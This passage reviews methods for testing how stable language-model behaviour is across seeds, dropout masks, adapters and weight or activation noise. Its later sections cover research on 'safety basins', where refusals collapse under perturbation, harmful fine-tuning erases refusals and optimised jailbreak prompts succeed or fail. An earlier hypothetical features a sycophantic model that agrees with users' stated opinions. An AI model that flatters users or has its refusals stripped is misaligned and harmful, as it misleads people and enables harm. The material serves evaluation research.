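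They then gave all 100 models a standard test and a harder one, HANS, which contains sentence pairs that share their words but differ in grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that assumes that shared words mean one sentence implies the other gets these pairs wrong, while guessing gets half of them right.

| Test | Worst run | Best run | Average |
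|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Any one of the 100 models would have represented the others well on the standard test, where two models chosen at random gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. On the swapped sentences, one run's accuracy is a poor guide to another's, because the standard deviation between runs was 17 percentage points. A hard test does not always separate the runs, since all 100 models failed on the passive sentences.

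McCoy and colleagues think the training data don't determine which strategy a model learns, because many sets of weights fit the data about equally well and chance decides which one a run reaches. Researchers often picture this as a landscape where each point is a set of weights and its height is the model's error. Training moves downhill into a basin. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that models that handled the grammar fairly well and models that relied on shared words lay in separate basins.

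If a researcher had applied PopulationLM to the run that scored 0% on swapped sentences, the fifty variants would probably have made the same mistake almost every time. The population would have shown correctly that this model relies on shared words, but it would not have shown that another run would get two thirds of the sentences right.

Some of the variation between runs comes from which questions happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT Base and BERT Large on a task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 points for BERT Base and 2.24 points for BERT Large. With an unlimited supply of test questions, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points. Real differences between runs therefore account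 for about 7% of the variance in BERT Base's scores (0.21²/0.80²) and 86% in BERT Large's. A comparison of seeds needs a large test set, because with a small one most of the measured variation may come from the choice of questions.

### Repeating the whole training

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if pre-training were repeated as well. Results from Sellam and colleagues support this. They trained BERT Base from scratch 25 times, fine-tuned each model several times, and measured how often two models gave the same answer.

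| Task | Same pre-training run | Different pre-training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard implication test | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS sentences where the shortcut fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The difference is again larger on the unusual sentences, and larger still for social bias. Sellam and colleagues trained classifiers on top of each model to identify which person a pronoun refers to, then measured how closely the errors followed the real share of men and women in 60 occupations. Accuracy was nearly the same for every seed, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the correlation with the occupational statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Depending on the checkpoint, a researcher could have reported that BERT has hardly any gender bias on this test or a great deal.

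The classifiers' own seeds explain only a small part of that range. The correlation, averaged over five classifiers, had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pre-training runs, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the pre-training seed had made no difference.

To draw conclusions from several runs, Sellam and colleagues propose a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap.

1. Draw 25 of the 25 runs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
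2. Draw the same number of test items as in the original test, also with replacement.
3. Calculate the result for each drawn run on the drawn items, and average over the runs.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 averages shows the uncertainty from runs and test items together.

Their example shows that leaving out one of the sources can make the evidence for a difference look stronger. To reduce the bias, they used training sentences with swapped pronouns, either adding them at the end of training or including them from the start. The correlation was 0.064 lower with the second method. Resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, which is no evidence of a difference.

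The method extends to dropout populations. The researcher keeps all fifty variants of each run drawn and averages over them, as Sellam and colleagues recommend for repeated fine-tuning of one checkpoint. This reduces the noise in each run's result without counting the variants as extra runs.

BERT is a masked model from 2018, so it matters whether newer causal models behave in the same way. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained causal models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared ten seeds at each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly consistent between seeds. The individual answers were much less so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ,

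κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance),

which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. By the end of training κ was about 0.5. If a question has four answers that the models choose equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Two models can have the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the test.

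Two of the fifty runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and lower final accuracy. Both were among the ten runs of the largest size. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that larger models are as stable as small ones. Far fewer models trained from multiple seeds are available at larger sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues note that another group trained ten versions of Llama-2 7B from different seeds but did not release the checkpoints.

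### Different models as the sample

Researchers can save the cost of training by using independently trained models that others have released. These models differ in architecture, data and size as well as in seed. Roberts and colleagues rejected such mixed groups as "intuitive but flawed", because they can hide a behaviour that appears only in some models, such as the larger ones.

That is a good reason not to average the models into one result, but researchers can still test them together if they record each model's size and check whether the behaviour depends on it. Trott, Taylor and colleagues did this with 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (February 2026). In their stories, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, with or without the first character's knowledge. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the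 old and new locations at the end of sentences such as "John thinks the book is in the".

They had run this test before on one OpenAI model, which is no longer available. The larger sample puts that result in context.

- Only 14 of the 41 models responded significantly to whether the character knew about the move.
- Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 74.5% for the best models and 82.7% for people. The model in the earlier study had scored about as well as the best of the 41, so it was far from typical.
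- Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the number of parameters.
- The effect of the character's knowledge was larger in people than in any of the models.

People named the old location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and most models did the same. The human effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language could in principle account for people's response to the wording, but not for the full size of their response to what the character knows. A researcher who tested one model would see only whether its effect was larger or smaller than the human one, and could not tell whether another model would give the opposite result.

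The count of 14 out of 41 may be too low, because a test with only twelve basic scenarios can miss small effects. An analysis of all the models together found a clear effect in the expected direction. The models also come from only five families, and many are a base model and its instruction-tuned version. If the correlation within a family were 0.5, the design effect for an average of 8.2 models per family would be 4.6, and the 41 models would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The p-value for the effect of model size treats all 41 as separate, so it is probably too small. Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they tested.

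### Whether masks can stand in for seeds

The compute needed to train from several seeds would matter less if variants made with different dropout masks disagreed in much the same way as separately trained models. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks from several random starting points, then made further versions of each trained network with dropout and three other methods. To compare two networks, they divided the share of images the networks labelled differently by the error rate. Without this correction, an inaccurate network would look usefully different just because it makes more random mistakes.

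The dropout versions made predictions close to those of the network they came from, but did not reach those of the other runs. At a given accuracy, separately trained networks differed more from one another than the variants produced by any of the four methods. The gap was wider for harder image sets and more powerful networks. Basins are a possible explanation. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that separately trained networks reliably end in different basins, whereas a dropout mask changes a network only around the place where its training ended.

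If the result carries over to PopulationLM, a population samples the neighbourhood of one solution and understates how much a newly trained model could differ. It may not carry over, because language models may differ from image classifiers, and Fort and colleagues drew their dropout rates at random instead of using 0.1 throughout.

The size of the error can be large. If σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_mask the standard deviation between masks within a run, the average over R runs with V variants each has a standard error of

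√(σ²_run/R + σ²_mask/(RV)).

Suppose that σ_run is 0.17, the value for McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences, and that σ_mask is 0.05. A researcher with fifty variants of one run would calculate a standard error of 0.05/√50, or 0.007. As an estimate for the training recipe, the variants' average has a standard error of 0.17, which is 24 times larger. Five variants from each of ten runs would take the same computing time to test, but the standard error would be 0.054.

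The spread across masks could still be useful even if it is smaller than the spread across runs, provided it is larger on the same questions. Suppose three questions have standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 across masks, and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 across runs. The masks then understate the uncertainty fivefold but still show which questions a new run is most likely to answer differently. The clustering that Fort and colleagues observed does not establish whether the two spreads are related in this way.

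Researchers can test it without training any new models. Sellam and colleagues released their 25 BERT models two years before the PopulationLM paper, and van der Wal and colleagues list a release of ten GPT-2 runs in the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. Roberts and colleagues rejected separately trained models because of the cost of training them, but these releases already cover three of the nine models they used.

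To run the test on the 565 typicality sentences, a researcher would first measure how much the log-odds of the category word vary across the 25 models without dropout, separately for each sentence. They would then make fifty variants of one model, measure the spread across those variants, and correlate the two spreads over the sentences. Repeating this for each of the 25 models would show whether the answer depends on which training run the researcher has. The whole test would take about 700,000 short predictions.

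### Adapters as a cheaper option

Training a model from scratch takes a lot of compute, even at the scale of BERT. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 models, each of which took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, for a total of 43,200. Fine-tuning takes far less time, but ordinary fine-tuning still updates every weight and produces a full new copy of the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged and trains a small correction. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. In a model that passes 4,096 numbers between layers, a square matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A eight rows, together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many as W. Ten such corrections take up 4% of the space of W, while ten fully fine-tuned copies would take up ten times its space.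 LoRA saves less training time than memory, since every example still has to pass through the whole model.

| Population | What the members share | Training for each member |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout variants | All the weights of one run | None |
| Adapters | The pre-trained weights, unchanged | A small fraction of the weights, on a small dataset |
| Full fine-tuning runs | The starting weights | All weights, on a small dataset |
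| Pre-training runs | Only the recipe | All weights, on the whole training text |

Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, trained several adapters for Mistral 7B on commonsense multiple-choice questions. They measured how much the models disagreed using mutual information across the ensemble. They argue that such an ensemble estimates uncertainty better than Monte Carlo dropout because it can reach several solutions, while dropout stays near a single solution.

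Their argument rests on earlier studies of separately trained networks, including one by Fort and colleagues. Those networks started from different random weights, whereas the adapters all modify the same pre-trained model and can change it only in a limited way. McCoy and colleagues' models reached different basins from a common starting point, but their fine-tuning could change every weight. It is therefore uncertain how much of the advantage adapters keep.

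An adapter ensemble suits a researcher who fine-tunes an open model and wants to know whether a behaviour would return if they repeated the fine-tuning. It cannot show whether the behaviour is an accident of pre-training, because every member starts from the same pre-trained model. Fine-tuning may also change the behaviour being tested. If the adapters are trained on common-sense questions, the ensemble shows how the fine-tuned models treat robins and penguins, which may differ from how the original model treats them.

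### Present in fifty variants and in two of ten runs

Suppose a model agrees with whatever opinion the user states, and so do all fifty of its dropout variants. The researcher then trains the model nine more times with new seeds and makes fifty variants of each run. The behaviour appears in every variant of the original run and one new run, and in no variant of the other eight. The intervals below are Wilson intervals at 95% confidence.

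| What the researcher counts | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of the original run | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Training runs | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| All variants, treated as independent | 100 of 500 | 17% to 24% |

The interval for the original run is correct for other random masks on that model. A company that plans to release this checkpoint should rely on that interval and should not be reassured by the eight runs without the behaviour. The interval for the training runs estimates how often the recipe produces a model that behaves this way, and with ten runs that estimate is very uncertain. The interval for all 500 variants is too narrow because of pseudoreplication, since the variants of each run always agreed.

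If the true rate is 20%, the researcher would have had an 80% chance of training a model without the behaviour in a single run, and fifty variants of that model would have lacked it too. With three runs, none would show the behaviour about half the time, and with ten runs, none would show it about 11% of the time. It takes fourteen runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

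## Adding random noise to weights and normalisation layers

Researchers can also make variants by adding small random numbers to the model's weights, or to offsets added after the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard size. Like dropout, this requires no retraining, but it doesn't switch any units off.

### What sets the size of the noise

The simplest formula for weight noise is

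θ′ = θ + σε,

where θ is the list of the base model's weights, ε is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. The same σ can be mild in one layer and severe in another. If σ is 0.001, the noise is 5% of the typical weight in a layer whose weights are around 0.02, but 50% in a layer whose weights are around 0.002.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, therefore scaled the noise to each layer:

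θ′ᵢ = θᵢ + α · ‖θᵢ‖ · dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖.

Here θᵢ is the vector of weights in layer i, dᵢ is a random vector with the same number of entries, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). With α = 0.1, each layer's weights move by 10% of their length.

Dropout can be measured on the same scale. Applying dropout at rate p before a weight matrix, with the usual rescaling, typically changes the matrix by √(p/(1 − p)) of its length, which is 33% at a rate of 0.1 and 50% at 0.2. PopulationLM's usual rate is a large change by this measure, although it affects whole units rather than adding small errors to all the weights.

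Noise after a normalisation layer follows the formula

y = Norm(x) + z, with z drawn from N(μ, σ²).

The list z has one number per unit, and the same z applies to every word in the text. The researcher chooses the average μ, which is normally zero, and the spread σ.

### Population Bayesian Transformers

This second formula comes from Population Bayesian Transformers (B-Trans), which Yang and Zhang introduced in *Many Minds from One Model* in December 2025. Their software draws a new z for every normalisation layer at the start of each response and keeps it until the response ends. The offsets for a model with 8 billion weights take up less than a megabyte.

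Yang and Zhang set σ by hand because they feared that learning it from a small dataset would damage the model's general ability. They acknowledge that using one value for all layers is a strong simplification. They present the Bayesian theory as motivation and do not claim to sample from the true posterior.

Yang and Zhang tested B-Trans on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, using Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen3. They compared it with the unmodified models, sampled at a high temperature, and measured Pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is correct. The two did about equally well with one answer per question, but B-Trans outperformed the unmodified models as K increased. They conclude that the noise leads the model to valid lines of reasoning that ordinary sampling misses.

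Pass@K does not establish that, because it rewards any variation in the answers. Random guessing among ten options scores 10% with one attempt and 65% with ten. Two models with the same accuracy can also have very different Pass@K scores, as in this invented case with two questions:

| | Chance of being right on question 1 | Chance of being right on question 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
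| Model with fixed answers | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Model with varying answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% |

The first model would look better in a stability test, since its answers stay the same under every perturbation. Yang and Zhang want varied answers, for creative tasks and for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), and do not offer B-Trans as a measure of stability. On 100 open-ended questions, its responses differed more in meaning than those of the base models. They also used it to generate the 16 attempts per question for a short round of reinforcement learning, and average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary sampling. They report one result per model, so the gain could partly reflect chance variation in training.

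Researchers could adapt B-Trans to test stability by saving fifty sets of offsets, running every question with each set, and reading the probabilities instead of sampling answers.

### Noise that changes at every word

If the software drew new noise for each word instead of holding z fixed, a different variant would write each one.

Suppose a response has to answer two yes-or-no questions whose answers should match. Half of the variants answer "yes" to each with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. For simplicity, the second answer depends only on the variant and not on the first answer. With fixed noise, the same variant gives both answers, so the probability of two "yes" answers is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 0.41. Two "no" answers are equally likely, so the response is consistent 82% of the time. With new noise for each word, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 both times, and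 the response is consistent only half the time, even though each variant favours one answer 90% of the time.

Noise redrawn for each word also averages out over a long text. If a variant's offsets change the log probability of each word by a constant 0.01, they change the log probability of a 100-word text by 1. Independent changes of the same size would typically add up to only 0.1, so a researcher would see less difference between runs than there is between variants.

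Yang and Zhang tested Qwen3-1.7B on 500 mathematics problems with σ = 0.02. The model solved 46.4% when the noise stayed fixed for the whole response and 40.2% when it was redrawn at every word. Consecutive reasoning steps were also less similar in meaning when the noise was redrawn. The difference in accuracy is about two standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, so the direction is plausible but the size is uncertain.

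### Small noise and shifted output scores

Gan and Isola (2026) reported in *Neural Thickets* that many random changes to the weights of a large, well-trained model improve it on a particular task, while such changes are very rare for small models. They made many noisy copies of a model, kept the best and combined their answers by vote, which was competitive with standard methods of further training. Some of what looks like a change in a model's reasoning may be a small change in its preference for certain words.

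Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from weight noise, then tested copies with unchanged weights. They added a fixed random bias to each copy's output scores (the numbers that the model converts into probabilities), which consistently made different tokens slightly more likely in each copy. On 500 mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3% without noise, 74.7% with a vote of weight-noise copies, and 81.3% with a vote of output-bias copies. Ordinary sampling with a vote reached 77.7%.

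For small noise, the change in the output scores is roughly proportional to the change in the weights. Dufour and colleagues used this rule to predict the scores and checked how often the predictions reproduced a change in the model's top-ranked token. The predictions reproduced 97.5% of these changes with noise of σ = 0.00025 and 89.7% at 0.001, the size used in their study, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006.

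If a behaviour disappears under weight noise, a researcher could test a second population of models with noise only on the output scores. If the behaviour disappears there too, it may have depended on a small difference between two words' scores, and the result is weak evidence about how the network computes it.

The proportional rule also explains when the variants' average output resembles the base model's. If the effect is proportional to the noise, positive and negative noise cancel, so the average output scores stay the same. With larger noise, the effects no longer cancel. Even with small noise, the average probabilities differ from the base model's. For example, a word with log-odds of 3 in the base model has a probability of 0.95. If half the variants give it log-odds of 1 and half give it 5, the average is still 3, but the average probability is 0.86.

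| Perturbation | How long one variant lasts | What averages to the base model | Changes it samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored dropout masks | All questions | Weights, but not probabilities | Loss of whole units |
| Weight noise | All questions, if the researcher saves the noise or its seed | Weights, but not probabilities | All directions equally, apart from scaling by layer |
| Offsets after normalisation | One response in B-Trans | Offsets, if μ = 0, but not probabilities | Shifts in each unit's usual activity |
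| Bias on output scores | All questions | Output scores, but not probabilities | Preferences for particular tokens |

The changes in all four methods are not aimed at any particular goal. This matters most for safety behaviours, because developers and users rarely change a model at random.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues measured how well models keep refusing harmful requests when noise is added to their weights. Their main models, now several generations old, were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They moved each model's weights along a random direction, scaled by a factor α from −0.5 to 0.5, and tested the altered models on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of typical refusal phrases.

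All four models kept about the same refusal rate over a range of α, beyond which the rate dropped almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. The same shape appeared with another set of requests and with a classifier instead of the phrase list. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a wider basin than the smaller Llama-2.

The VISAGE score summarises a basin as the percentage of requests the model refuses, averaged over the perturbed models. The paper uses three random directions for each original model, because averaging over eight gave nearly the same result. The failure rates in the table come from all 520 AdvBench requests.

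| Model | Requests not refused, without noise | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct (with Llama-2's system prompt) | 0.38% | 90.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.19% | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.0 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.4 |

(Another table in the same paper gives Vicuna 73.3.) Without noise, the models failed on between one and thirteen requests, so the single checkpoints looked nearly alike. The scores separate them more clearly, but they also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. An earlier Mistral model scored from 21 to 86 with different system prompts.

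The definition of VISAGE is ambiguous. The text describes an average over all sampled models, but the formula has a condition that, read literally, leaves out models that refuse nothing. Suppose one basin extends to α = ±0.2 and another to ±0.4, and models refuse everything inside the basin and nothing outside it. Averaging over all models up to ±0.5 gives scores of 40 and 80. With the condition, both basins score 100, so the score no longer measures width.

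Part of the collapse may also come from general damage to the model. Llama-2 stopped writing fluently once α passed about 0.4 in either direction, and nonsense counts as a failure to refuse under the phrase list. Loss of fluency does not explain every failure, since the model answered one harmful request in fluent text at α = −0.25.

By the length measure above, dropout at 0.1 before every weight matrix corresponds to α = 0.33. One of Llama-2's refusals failed at a smaller α, although dropout moves the weights in a different kind of direction. A safety test with dropout should therefore include rates below 0.1.

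Testing a population of perturbed variants can also make a model look safer than it is. Peng and colleagues tried prompts that other researchers had optimised to get past a particular model's refusals. Many stopped working when the weights changed slightly. The model's failures to refuse these prompts are brittle in PopulationLM's sense, but they still occur in the checkpoint that users run. The evidence for Llama-2 is limited because only four such prompts worked on the unperturbed model.

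### Whether the flat region is flat

A yes-or-no score can hide a gradual decline. Suppose the probability that a model begins with a refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and then 0.45 as the noise grows. If the model always picks the more probable of two openings, it refuses at the first four noise levels but not at the fifth, so the score drops suddenly.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found this difference when they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. Basins appeared when they marked each generated answer right or wrong, and smooth curves appeared when they used the probabilities. They do not think the cut-off explains everything, because the noisy models often phrased an answer differently and still reached the same result. This is a reason for a population study to record the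 probability of refusal along with the verdict. Zero failures on 80 requests is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

Chen and colleagues also disagree with Peng and colleagues about whether ordinary abilities have basins. Peng and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 on algebra, history and foreign policy, found that performance changed gradually, and concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. According to their abstract, performance peaks in the unperturbed model, but the foreign policy score was slightly higher at α = 0.15. Chen and colleagues found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding, and these basins grew with model size. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still repeats the earlier contrast between safety and ordinary abilities. Differences in scoring may explain some of the disagreement.

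Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that adding noise to the activations (the numbers that pass through the network) raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27% in several open models, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. B-Trans also adds noise to the activations, using offsets that stay fixed for each response, but Yang and Zhang did not test its effect on refusals.

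### Random steps and directed changes

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that the training data determine. A model that withstands random changes may not withstand this one.

A model with only two weights can be drawn as a point on a map. Suppose it refuses harmful requests everywhere nearby, except in a wedge one degree wide that starts next to the point and runs due east. A step in a random direction has a 1 in 360 chance of landing in the wedge, so fifty random variants would all miss it 87% of the time, and the researcher would report that the behaviour is perfectly stable. Fine-tuning that pushes the weights due east would land in the wedge every time.

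The problem is far worse in real models, which have billions of weights. For n weights, the average absolute cosine of the angle between a random direction and any chosen one is about √(2/(πn)). With 7 billion weights this is about 0.00001, so a random step typically moves only about a hundred-thousandth of its length along the harmful direction. Peng and colleagues note that random directions are nearly at right angles to the path of fine-tuning, and they used the line between the original and the fine-tuned model to plot that path.

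Testing more random directions does not show that a behaviour will survive fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues state with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at σ = 0.01. Such a claim requires only 44 random directions without a failure, so a population of 50 could support it. But up to 10% of directions could still cause failures, and fine-tuning could follow one of them.

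Chen and colleagues do prove a link between random and directed changes. If p is the average score of the noisy models, then after any change of length L to the weights the average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In their example, σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, so the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 when L reaches 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about σ√n, or roughly 260 for a model of this size. The guarantee thus covers directed changes about 68,000 times shorter than the random ones the model withstood, and it applies to the average of the noisy models rather than to the checkpoint.

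In these experiments, the outcome depended on the kind of change. A search for the most damaging direction found one in which even the smallest step tested destroyed every ability. The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and an official further-trained version behaved much like a random direction. Fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset produced a narrower basin, and fine-tuning on harmful data made refusals collapse quickly while other abilities remained intact. Random noise may therefore be a fair stand-in for further training that resembles the original training, though one pair of models is little evidence.

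Peng and colleagues also claim that their VISAGE score predicts how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. Their evidence is that Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna and refused slightly more after both had been fine-tuned on harmful examples. With two models, the order would match by chance half the time. The models' refusal rates on the 520 requests differed by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and both had lost most of their refusals. When the training data also contained safe examples, both kept refusing.

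Later work measures chosen directions instead. *AsFT* (2025) compared the direction from an unaligned model to its safety-trained version with harmful directions at right angles to it. Refusals survived much larger changes along the first, so its name for the region is a "narrow safety basin". *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) calculates how quickly safety changes along a direction V:

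[S(α + δ) − S(α − δ)] / 2δ,

where S(α) is the safety score after moving the weights by αV, and δ is 0.1. If the score is 0.95 on one side and 0.75 on the other, the sensitivity is 1.

Random directions remain useful for comparing versions of a model under the same noise. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) used them to compare four ways of fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and its own method had the highest VISAGE score, 56.1. But a developer who wants to know whether refusals will survive a planned round of fine-tuning has to run that fine-tuning on a copy, preferably with several seeds, and test the result.
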